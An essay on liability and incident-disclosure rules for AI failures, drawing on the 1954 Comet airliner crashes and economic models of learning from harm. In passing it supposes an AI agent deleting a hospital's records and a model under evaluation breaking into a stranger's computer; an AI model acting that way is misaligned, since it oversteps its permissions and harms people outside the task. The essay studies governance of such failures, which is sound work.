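# Incident disclosure and liability for AI failures: weighing what failures teach against the harm they do

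## What a failure reveals and who pays for it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails in use, liability rules determine who pays for the harm, and disclosure rules determine who must be told about the failure, how soon and in what detail. These rules conflict because a frank written account of a failure can help other companies avoid repeating it, but it can also help an injured person win a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious failures, but how reporting should fit with liability is still disputed. Civil aviation faced the same problem decades earlier, and one of its cases illustrates it unusually clearly.

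### The Comet losses of 1954

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, grounded its fleet while engineers modified the aircraft against every cause they could think of, which did not include metal fatigue in the passenger cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet fell into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

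Metal fatigue is the weakening of metal by repeated loading, even when the metal would easily bear the same load once. A pressurised cabin goes through one cycle of loading on every flight. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the fuselage split at the corner of a squarish window after about 3,060 cycles, 1,230 of them in service. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, although De Havilland had expected 10,000.

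The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that de Havilland tested a section of the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, when British rules required only one and a third times. In 1953 the company put the same section through some 16,000 further cycles and took the result as proof of an ample margin. But the earlier pressure test had made the section tougher than any cabin in service. It had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners slightly, which relieved the stress there on every later cycle. The section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, so the stresses around them may have differed from those in a complete aircraft. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, observed that every test is "to some extent a compromise", since a laboratory can seldom reproduce the conditions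 of service completely.

The dead and their families suffered most. De Havilland lost its lead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*, the Comet 1 never carried another passenger, and the redesigned Comet 4 entered service only in 1958, the same year as the much larger Boeing 707. The state supplied the naval salvage crews and the laboratory. It remained unclear who would pay for the grounded aircraft. When a member of parliament asked in February 1955, the minister answered that it was a commercial matter between the builder and the airline (Hansard, 1955).

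Rival manufacturers got the findings free. They could read in a public report how high the stress at a window corner might run, why a cabin that had already been strength-tested gave misleading results, and how to test a whole fuselage in water. The FAA judges that the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised fuselages fatigue. A 1956 revision of the British rules required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. It is harder to say how much the inquiry shaped the 707 itself. Boeing and other manufacturers of the time followed a "fail-safe" approach, in which other parts of the structure take up the load when one part cracks. But Boeing's prototype first flew on 15 July 1954, three weeks after the cabin split in the tank and three months before the public hearings began, so Boeing must have settled the basic structure by then.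 It went on to build 855 of the 707s, against fewer than 70 Comet 4s for airline service by Smithsonian magazine's count, though size and timing also explain some of that gap.

### The informational externality

Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The informational externality of a failure is the benefit that others draw from it without paying for it. Boeing did not pay for the fuselage tested in the tank, and neither did the passengers who later flew safely in cabins designed with fatigue in mind. To de Havilland, the lesson was worth only what the company could do with it, minus whatever its competitors gained.

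A company that cannot charge others for the lessons of its failures may try fewer new things than would be best for everyone, which is a reason to treat it leniently when something fails. But it also has little motive to investigate a failure fully and publish the results, so there is reason to require it to do both. The Comet findings reached de Havilland's rivals because a minister ordered a public inquiry and a government laboratory did most of the investigating. With only market incentives, the company might well have quietly redesigned the windows.

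The benefit is also not automatic. After the Elba crash, the wreckage lay on the seabed and the engineers guessed wrongly at the cause. Another 21 people died before anyone learned the lesson of the first crash. Harm can also be an externality, just as information can. When victims go uncompensated, they bear the losses from a failure while others benefit from what it teaches.

### Why some AI faults appear only in use

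Developers test AI models before release by running standard evaluations and by "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that such tests cover the failures that testers anticipated, under controlled conditions. After release, people attack the system in new ways and customers use it for purposes its developers never considered, and it may behave in ways that did not appear in testing. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, because the same language model may draft contracts in one office and operate software in another, and each setting can produce different failures. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw on the study of industrial accidents to argue that severe failures become inevitable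 over time in sufficiently complex systems, whatever checks are made beforehand.

Economists have formally modelled whether this means society should tolerate some failures in order to learn from them, a question that belongs to the case for leaving room for failure. After an airliner crashes, a navy can raise the wreckage and a government laboratory can examine it. The evidence left by an AI failure is mostly data: what the user typed, what the system produced, which actions it took and with what permissions, which version of the model was running, and who had approved the last change to its safeguards. Most of this data sits on the computers of the company that develops or runs the system, so outsiders cannot retrieve it on their own.

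That company often holds the only logs, though some evidence also lies with cloud providers or with other firms that have built the model into their own products. The company does not always see the harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Harm spread thinly over many people may escape the company's monitoring and come to light only when those people complain or a journalist looks into it. Someone who was hurt may know that something went wrong but be unable to find out why, because the company that could work it out does not know that anyone was hurt. Keeping more logs would help, but would give users somewhat less privacy.

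### Incidents, near misses and failed tests

Definitions of an AI incident vary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, such as injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. Wei and Heim also count events that could have caused harm but did not. It is clearer to call those events near misses and reserve "incident" for events that led to harm. An AI agent deleting a hospital's records is an incident, but if a technician happens to cancel the command in time, it is a near miss. Statutes set their own definitions, which matter a good deal for compulsory reporting.

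The two events in the hospital may have the same cause and offer the same lesson, but their legal consequences differ sharply. After a near miss, usually nobody has a claim for damages and nobody outside the company knows it happened, so others learn of it only if the company discloses it. Older high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically for this reason. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

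Failures in testing or internal use also differ from failures of deployed systems, which serve customers or otherwise act in the outside world. Tests are meant to produce failures where they hurt nobody, and internal use, in which a company's own staff work with a model before release, normally exposes only the company. Such failures can still be informative if someone interprets them correctly. De Havilland's 1953 test ended, four months before Elba, when the cabin skin cracked from fatigue at the corner of a window. The same weakness later destroyed the aircraft, but the test had reassured the engineers because the crack came so late. The distinction also depends on the test being contained. If a model under evaluation breaks into a stranger's computer and does damage there, the stranger has suffered an incident, whatever the company calls it.

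### The legal terms

Under a negligence rule, whoever caused the harm pays only if they took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. In his report on the Comet crashes to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, Lord Cohen found no negligence by anyone, since de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. If a civil court had agreed, the company would have owed the families nothing under a negligence rule, but would have had to compensate them under strict liability.

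In law, a development risk is a danger that nobody could have known about when the product was released. The Comet's weakness is less clearly a development risk than the finding suggests. De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he knew the early overpressure might have lengthened the life of the test cabin, but had thought the margin was big enough to absorb the difference. Lord Cohen accepted this as reasonable given what was known at the time. The FAA, with hindsight, calls the reuse of the cabin a "significant misstep". After the 1956 rule, a manufacturer who did the same would have had no such defence, so a failure can also raise the standard of care for everyone who comes later.

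Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents and data to the other. It can bring out logs that the public would never otherwise see, but it can also discourage a company from writing things down. McGregor (2026) makes this argument from experience in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and hoped that companies would contribute to it, but few have. He thinks companies are among those best placed to explain their own failures, and that they hold back because a candid internal account is what an opposing lawyer would want to find.

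Privilege is a rule that keeps certain records, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, from being used in court or disclosed to the other side. A safe harbour is a promise to reduce or waive legal penalties for those who meet stated conditions, such as reporting a failure promptly.

How much a safe harbour costs victims depends on whether it covers penalties, compensation or both. A penalty punishes or deters, and the money usually goes to the state. Compensation goes to the injured person and is meant to make good the loss. A legislature can waive the fine for a company that reports its own failure and still leave the company liable to the people it hurt. It can also protect the company from both, but then the victims bear the loss. People arguing about "immunity" for AI developers often don't make clear which protection they mean.

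### Who learns of the failure

Different recipients of a disclosure need different information. Victims need to know that an AI system played a part in what happened to them, and how, in enough detail to decide whether to bring a claim. Regulators need detail they can act on, and they can compare reports from several companies to find patterns that no one company would see. Other developers need to know the technical cause and the remedy, but usually don't need the names of the people involved. The public, including customers, journalists and legislators, needs to know enough to judge which products and companies deserve trust. But publishing an exact method of attack before anyone has fixed the weakness may cause new harm.

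The Comet inquiry served all of these audiences. Lawyers for the estates of the dead captain and first officer took part, the minister received the report, competitors could read it, and *Time*'s *The Fate of Yoke Peter* described British science as telling the world the story "without excuse or coverup". AI companies and governments can inform some of these audiences and not others, and mostly they will have to choose. A confidential report to a regulator may lead to a repair without the victim learning what happened, and a private exchange between developers may spread a fix quickly while the public hears nothing. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and note that few try both to teach an industry and to hold companies to account, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine for what it reports will not volunteer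 much.

There are four competing views on how the law should treat the information an AI failure reveals. The first is that liability should be lower than the full cost of the harm, because everyone gains from what early use reveals. The second is that companies should face full liability, so that they take proper care and lawsuits force disclosure of the facts. The third is that the law should protect those who report failures, through privilege or safe harbour, because people speak more freely when their words can't be used against them. The fourth is that the law should require reports and punish those who don't make them.

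Much of the disagreement is about facts. Supporters of protection from liability assume that fear of being held liable keeps people quiet, which the record of other industries can partly confirm or refute. Everyone who wants more reporting assumes that reports lead to repairs, but if nobody reads the reports, granting immunity to obtain them achieves little. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm a lesson can justify when the people who suffer the harm are seldom the ones who benefit from the lesson.

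## The case for leaving room for failure

People who want lighter liability for new technology argue that some dangers appear only in use. If the first companies to use a technology had to pay for all the harm it caused, they might never begin, and everyone would lose the chance to learn from their failures. Writers on engineering and politics made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Economists have since modeled it, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about how people learn.

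### Learning from error

Henry Petroski, who taught engineering and history at Duke University, regarded a new design as a hypothesis that failure can disprove. Novel Investor's notes on his 1985 book *To Engineer is Human* quote him calling failure "central to understanding engineering", because designers aim above all to prevent it. Success can mislead them. Northwestern University (2012) reported a lecture in which Petroski said that a few years of success can erase a century of lessons. He imagined that the Titanic had never met its iceberg. Every safe crossing would have seemed to confirm that the design was sound, and rival shipbuilders would have copied it in larger and faster ships, with the same faulty bulkheads and fewer lifeboats, until one of those ships hit an iceberg.

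Petroski put a similar view to American judges, who have to decide whether a designer was careful enough. The *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods*, which he wrote for their Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, has a section titled "Successful Designs Can Lead to Failure".

Petroski gives good reason to study failures and to distrust a clean record, but less reason to permit more failures. Engineers can learn by breaking things on purpose, as the Comet investigators did in their water tank, and nobody learns from an accident until someone investigates it.

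Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, applied this point to policy. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and pioneers suffer from their faults. Later users find more of the faults and share the cost of correcting them. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, which leaves more faults in whatever people already use.

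Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, which means recovering from it afterwards. He thought a society needed both, but that people who relied on anticipation would run out of money, because the harms that might happen vastly outnumber those that have. Only large organisations could afford all the precautions, so they would crowd out smaller ones. When something unexpected went wrong, they would all respond in the same way, probably too late. He preferred to guard against the worst and most likely dangers and to rely on variety for the rest. In energy, that meant using several sources, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

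Wildavsky (1987), in *Searching for safety*, developed this into a general theory in which every safety measure trades one danger for another. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes Wildavsky's ideal as a society in which very many people make small forays into the unknown, some of which end badly. The size of the forays matters because a mistake that reaches everyone at once leaves nobody unharmed to learn from it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. His reasoning about nuclear power implies that trial and error would be poorly suited to a single AI model on which many industries came to depend.

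Pioneers may pay for their own unreliable machines, but Wildavsky also said little about people who suffer from a trial they never chose to join, such as a family living near a reactor. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, describes Wildavsky's argument as a preference for dealing with damage through markets rather than through regulation in advance. But a company in a market corrects mistakes that hurt its own business, and if the harm falls on strangers, it may not respond until they sue. Trial and error may therefore need liability to work.

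### Whether waiting teaches anything

In 2023, some researchers called for a pause in AI development, partly to give people time to understand the risks. Gans (2025) replied in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that waiting helps only if people learn while they wait.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models a planner who decides how widely society should adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which society has adopted it. Adopting AI in half of its possible uses therefore gives the planner an even chance of discovering the harm in that period, while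 the planner has no chance of discovering it without any adoption.

Gans (2024, manuscript) shows that if the planner can withdraw AI later, full adoption is worthwhile when b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the expected benefit of continuing if no harm has appeared, where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period.

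In a constructed example, AI brings a benefit of 1, has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, and does damage of 3 if it is. The planner gives both periods equal weight. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If AI proves harmless, which has a 60 per cent chance, the second period brings a benefit of 1, so the expected gain from that period is 0.6. The expected total is a gain of 0.4, despite the first-period loss. A planner who waits avoids that loss but enters the second period knowing no more than before.

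The case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. If society cannot withdraw AI after discovering the harm, full adoption with the same numbers loses 0.2 in each period, and the knowledge comes too late to use. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious. A mildly pessimistic planner may still want some early adoption to learn enough to decide about the rest.

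Early adoption has no such advantage if laboratory tests can reveal the harm. Gans thinks these tests work best for things that behave the same way in use, such as many drugs and building materials. They work less well where people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI, for instance, might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, and later give them new ways to learn. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

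Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether or when the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, which increases with how powerful the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best course is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and waiting to use it in more dangerous ones until the risk looks low enough.

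For an illustration in an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume a 20 per cent chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it also makes a disaster more damaging. Under these assumptions, twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

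Gans and his opponents disagree mainly about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. In the 2023 version they concede that early adoption may speed up learning, though it may also increase the risk. They also concede that it might be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first. For much of his argument, Gans assumes that learning depends entirely on adoption. AI probably falls between these assumptions, since testers find some faults before release and users find others afterwards. Neither side checks its assumption against the history of a real technology.

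In both models, a quiet period also counts as good news. Petroski's example of the Titanic shows why this can be misleading. A hundred safe crossings show that a ship can handle ordinary seas, but they are very weak evidence that it would survive hitting an iceberg. Similarly, a year without a serious AI failure is reassuring only about the uses and attacks that people tried that year.

The two sides' policy recommendations are closer than their models suggest. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose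 between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use what it learns to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

These points do not yet justify lower liability, because a government can permit a trial and still make the company pay for any harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and lighter liability would leave them bearing less of it. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after the event does better than restrictions in advance in many of the cases he models. An argument for leniency has to show that full liability would prevent worthwhile trials.

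Some evidence suggests that liability can discourage innovation. Gans cites work by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability in that field. The fall in patents doesn't show whether the missing implants would have been any good, or whether anyone would have learned much from their failures.

### A negligence rule that pays for information

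Economists have mostly favoured strict liability for unknown risks, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes has every reason to investigate the danger and take the right precautions. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) points out that this reasoning assumes the company can learn what it needs from private tests. The paper cites a study which claimed that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States later turned out to have serious side effects that the trials had missed. If people can learn about a danger only through use, and everyone can see the results, each user produces knowledge that benefits others.

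Their model has two periods and many potential users, ranked from most to least by how much they stand to gain. The user at position u gains B − u. Everyone believes with probability p that the technology is risky. If it is, a user who spends x on care causes expected harm h(x) to other people, which falls as x rises. Once use in the first period reaches a certain level, everyone knows whether the technology is risky. In the second period, nobody should use it if it is risky, and everyone who gains from it can use it without precautions if it is harmless.

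Under strict liability, a user pays x for care and expects to pay p·h(x) in compensation. People take part only if they gain more than the total, and they ignore what others would learn from them. Under negligence, a user who takes due care, the level the law requires, pays only x, so more people take part. A regulator can control how many by raising or lowering that level. To attract v units of use, it sets due care at B − v.

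#### A constructed example

Suppose the keenest user gains B = 10 and the technology is risky with probability p = 0.5. If it is risky, a user who spends 2 on care causes harm of 20, and one who spends 8 causes harm of 10. Two units of use in the first period are enough to show whether the technology is risky.

Under strict liability, a user who spends 2 on care expects to pay 10 in compensation, for a total of 12. Spending 8 on care lowers the expected compensation to 5 but raises the total to 13, and no other level of care brings the total below 12. Even the user who benefits most from the technology gains only 10, so nobody uses it, nobody learns anything, and welfare is 0 in both periods.

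Now suppose the regulator adopts a negligence rule and sets due care at 8. Everyone who gains more than 8 from the technology uses it, which makes two units of use. These users gain 18 and spend 16 on care, while other people suffer expected harm of 10, so the net loss in the first period is 8. In the second period, there is an even chance that everyone knows the technology is harmless, in which case its use is worth 50. Otherwise nobody uses it, so the expected gain is 25. Total welfare is 17.

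A planner with full control could do slightly better by keeping the same two units of use but having those users spend only 2 on care. The first period would then have a loss of 6, and the total would be 19. The regulator can't achieve this by setting due care at 2, because everyone who gains more than 2 would become a user. There would be eight units of use instead of two, and the harm would far outweigh the value of the lesson.

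| Rule | Units of use | Expected harm to others | First-period result | Expected second-period gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, due care of 8 | 2 | 10 | −8 | 25 | 17 |
| Negligence, due care of 2 | 8 | 80 | −48 | 25 | −23 |
| Ideal case | 2 | 20 | −6 | 25 | 19 |

In this example, a court would normally set due care at 2, the level that minimizes the combined cost of care and harm. That ordinary negligence rule does worse than strict liability. Leniency works here only because the regulator sets an unusually strict standard that keeps most people out.

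With due care at 8, the victims also bear expected harm of 10 without compensation, while early users come out 2 ahead and later users gain 25. Whether or not that could ever be fair, the economics doesn't require it. Suppose the government kept strict liability and paid a subsidy of 4 for each unit of early use. The same two units would take part, users would choose care of 2, and every victim would receive full compensation. Welfare would be 19, at a cost to the government of 8. Goeschl and Pfrommer compare only liability rules, so they do not consider this possibility. The public benefit of early use is a reason to support it, but that support could come from taxpayers instead of victims.

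#### When negligence does better

In the first period, negligence can beat strict liability only if too few people would use the technology under strict liability to settle the question. If enough people would use it even while paying for all the harm, they would settle the question anyway, and strict liability would give the best result.

The knowledge must also be worth more than the losses incurred in obtaining it. In the example, raising the chance that the technology is risky from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the expected second-period gain to 12.5 and increases the first-period loss to 13, so the trial is no longer worthwhile. Nor is the trial worthwhile if it takes six units of use to learn whether the technology is risky. The regulator would have to lower due care to 4, and even if that much care held the harm per user to 16, the first-period loss would be 30, more than the expected second-period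 gain of 25.

Higher stakes favour a negligence rule where nobody would use the technology under strict liability. Doubling all the benefits and costs in the example quadruples the value of the knowledge, from 25 to 100, while the ideal planner's cost of obtaining it rises only from 6 to 10. The number of test users stays the same, but a harmless technology is worth more to each later user and attracts more of them. Goeschl and Pfrommer prove that negligence is the better rule in such cases once the stakes are high enough. They do not account for damage that continues after people stop using the technology, which may be the main worry for some high-stakes technologies.

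In the second period, strict liability is always the better rule, because there is nothing left to learn. Leniency should therefore end once the question is settled.

### The development-risk defence

European law already contains a version of this leniency. Manufacturers face strict liability for defective products, but the development-risk defence lets them escape it if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The 1985 Product Liability Directive included the defence but allowed member states to exclude it. Legal systems still differ on who should bear unknown risks, and Goeschl and Pfrommer note that German environmental law imposes strict liability for them.

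In 2024 the EU replaced the old directive with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The new directive keeps the defence in Article 11. To use it, the manufacturer must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew. Member states may keep existing exclusions from the defence, and may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

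The 2024 directive also extends the period over which a manufacturer's defence is assessed. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could rely on the state of knowledge when it put the product into circulation. The new defence also takes in the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still supply software updates has that control. If an AI company runs a model on its own servers and researchers discover a defect a year after release, the company may lose the defence for harm the model does after the discovery.

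In this respect the defence resembles Goeschl and Pfrommer's model. Early victims of an undiscoverable defect receive nothing under the directive, but once the defect is known, manufacturers have to pay for the harm it causes, so a failure at one company can end the defence for all the others.

The defence otherwise bears only a loose resemblance to Goeschl and Pfrommer's model. Their regulator uses a demanding standard of care to keep the trial small, whereas the defence applies equally to a cautious pilot and to a product with a hundred million users. Everyone in their model also suspects the danger from the start. Under the directive, a court would have to decide how much suspicion makes a defect discoverable, and the Comet inquiry shows how hard it can be to say what engineers ought to have known. The defence itself also does not oblige a manufacturer to tell anyone else what it learned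 from the accident, so victims go without compensation and the public may still learn nothing.

### Testing the model's assumptions

Goeschl and Pfrommer assume that everyone can see whether harm has occurred, which they call "an obvious modelling shortcut". The assumption is reasonable for one of their examples, in which genetically modified crops spread into a neighbouring field and the neighbour can no longer sell his harvest as unmodified. It fits AI less well, because victims may not know that an AI system was at fault and the company may hold the only logs.

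If the harm stays hidden, society bears the cost of the trial but learns nothing from it. In the constructed example, the trial costs 8 and the knowledge is worth 25, so the negligence rule is worthwhile only if the chance of the facts becoming public is above 32 per cent. That figure is generous to the rule because it assumes people know when they have learned nothing. They might take silence as proof of safety and use a dangerous technology without precautions. Anyone who argues for lighter liability on the ground that society learns from failures therefore needs a way to make the facts public.

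The model also has many small users, such as farmers, each of whom gains almost nothing from the knowledge that one field produces. But a few large companies develop the most capable AI, and each learns a lot from its own customers. Suppose a single company controlled every use of the technology in the constructed example and kept all the benefits. Under strict liability, it would lose 6 in the first period after compensating everyone it harmed, then expect to gain 25 in the second, so it would go ahead even without leniency. Real AI companies can't keep all the benefits, because rivals learn from their failures and copy their products. They still keep much more than a farmer does, which weakens the case for excusing them from compensation.

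It isn't obvious, either, that AI is underused. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Since OpenAI released it under ordinary liability law, this doesn't show what would have happened under strict liability for all harm. But supporters of leniency would need to point to useful AI products that companies are holding back for fear of liability. They might find some in medicine, where a single error can lead to a large claim.

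The last assumption is that the risk stays the same between the two periods. A genetically modified crop may change little from one season to the next, but AI companies change their models often, and a fault in one version may disappear or take a different form in the next. Some lessons do last, because metal fatigue threatened every pressurised aircraft, whoever built it, and a weakness common to many language models could be just as general. But other developers may learn very little from a mistake in one company's settings.

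A harmless trial of a weak system is also limited evidence about a stronger one if, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, damage increases with a technology's capabilities. Gans adds that by the time a harm appears, developers may be so committed to one technical approach that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible, which would make even a correct lesson hard to apply.

These problems compound. Suppose that in the constructed example the results of early use have a 60 per cent chance of becoming public and a 50 per cent chance of still applying to the next version. The expected value of the lesson then falls from 25 to 7.5, which is less than the 8 lost in the first period.

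## The case for full liability, with lawsuits as a source of facts

A company that must pay for the harm its product does has a reason to find out before launch how harmful the product is. Supporters of full liability add that if the company never looks, or keeps quiet about what it finds, the people it hurts can sue and use the lawsuit to uncover the facts. The economics of looking before launch is well worked out, but it is harder to establish whether lawsuits inform anyone besides the two sides, and that depends a good deal on how the cases end.

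### A reason to look before launch

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) considered someone who does not know whether an activity is dangerous but can pay a fixed sum to find out, for example by running extra laboratory tests. He found that under strict liability this person buys the information when its value to society justifies the price, and then takes the right amount of care.

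Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new product is dangerous. A dangerous product will do harm of 100, unless the company adds a safeguard that costs 30 and cuts the harm to 10. A test that shows whether the product is dangerous costs 5. Without the test, the company should skip the safeguard, which is too expensive for a product that is probably harmless, and the expected harm is 20. With the test, the company spends 5 for certain and has a 20 per cent chance of another 40 in safeguard costs and remaining harm, for an expected total of 13. The company will therefore run the test if it has to pay for all the harm, but not if it pays for none of it.

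Under negligence, a company's incentive to test depends on what courts count as careless. If a court asks only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew, the company spends less by not testing. A company that didn't test had no good reason to add the safeguard, so it owes nothing, while a company that tests spends 11 on average on the test and the safeguard. If the court also asks whether the company should have tested, the company that didn't is liable, and testing becomes the cheaper choice again. A court that judges by hindsight, demanding whatever care the true danger called for, can make companies test too much. In the example, the information saves society 12 but saves the company 14, because a company with the safeguard in place owes nothing for the harm that remains. The company would buy a test priced at 13, which is more than the information is worth to society.

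If liability depended only on what a developer knew, it would discourage developers from testing their models for dangerous abilities. American courts have sometimes applied a stricter standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs of the time had none either, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost without one. By this reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap test could not defend itself by showing that its competitors had skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues think courts may also consider voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

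Insurance complicates Shavell's result. In the example, a company that runs the test pays 13 on average, but either 5 or 45 depending on the test result. An untested company could buy full insurance for 20. A company that dislikes risk might prefer the certain 20 and skip the test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, prove that this can happen under both strict liability and negligence, even when the information is free. They also cite evidence that insurance absorbs much of the cost of liability in practice. American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, and one study found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors had to pay personally. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after a claim.

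Shavell's company also has no reason to tell anyone what it learned. After it runs the test and fixes or drops the product, its competitors may release products with the same fault. Liability can give a company a motive to investigate, which de Havilland's rivals never needed, but someone else has to make the results public.

### How a lawsuit changes a reputation

In the 1990s, physicians' organisations in several countries asked for strict liability to replace negligence in medical malpractice, even though this would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira's *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) attributes this to doctors' fear for their reputations. Insurance covers the damages but not the loss of patients who have read that the doctor was careless.

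Their theory has four steps. In the first, revelation, lawyers use discovery to obtain internal emails and question witnesses under oath. In the second, diffusion, journalists report what the lawyers found. Court papers save reporters work because they are full of detail and quotations, and anyone who reports them accurately is largely safe from a libel suit. In the third, certification, people believe the story because it comes from a court. One of thirty journalists Shapira interviewed said that merely writing "according to court documents" makes a story more credible.

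In the attribution step, customers decide whether the failure was bad luck or a sign of worse to come. Jacob and Shapira draw on a study of air crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. An airline's share price fell significantly when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the crash on something internal, such as poor maintenance. When the newspaper blamed the weather or a mistake by ground crew at the airport, investors did not mark the shares down.

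The liability rule matters most for attribution. In a negligence case, the lawyers argue about what the defendant knew and when, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how it compared with others in the same business, all of which future customers also want to know. In a strict liability case, the lawyers need only establish the damage and whether the defendant caused it. Jacob and Shapira give the example of a dangerous driver. Under strict liability, people might not see a pattern until the driver had caused ten accidents, whereas a negligence suit over the first accident could show that the driver had been watching films at the wheel.

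They also argue that counting accidents without asking about fault would punish the wrong people. A death would count against a surgeon whether or not the surgeon could have prevented it, so the best surgeons would avoid the sickest patients. Those patients would end up with surgeons who had little reputation to lose.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. American lawyers call product liability strict, but in cases about a bad design or a missing warning, courts usually weigh the costs and benefits of what the manufacturer did, much as they would in a negligence case. A claim for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant, also gives lawyers a reason to find out what the company knew. A strict liability case over an AI system could therefore still be informative if it concerned the system's design.

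Jacob and Shapira recommend negligence for new technologies such as self-driving cars, whereas most writers have recommended strict liability. Their main example is a crash in May 2016 that killed a man whose Tesla was using Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise. Reporters at first blamed the car's cameras, and Tesla's shares fell by about 3 per cent. Seven months later, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reported that it had found no defect, and the coverage became favourable to Tesla.

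The Tesla Autopilot crash is an odd example for a theory of lawsuits, because a regulator investigated it. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators have too little money to examine every crash and tend to be judged on fines and caseloads. Certification also makes people believe a finding whether or not it is complete, and the regulator's account did not settle the matter. A consumer group accused the agency of accepting Tesla's propaganda, and later in 2017 another federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board, found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

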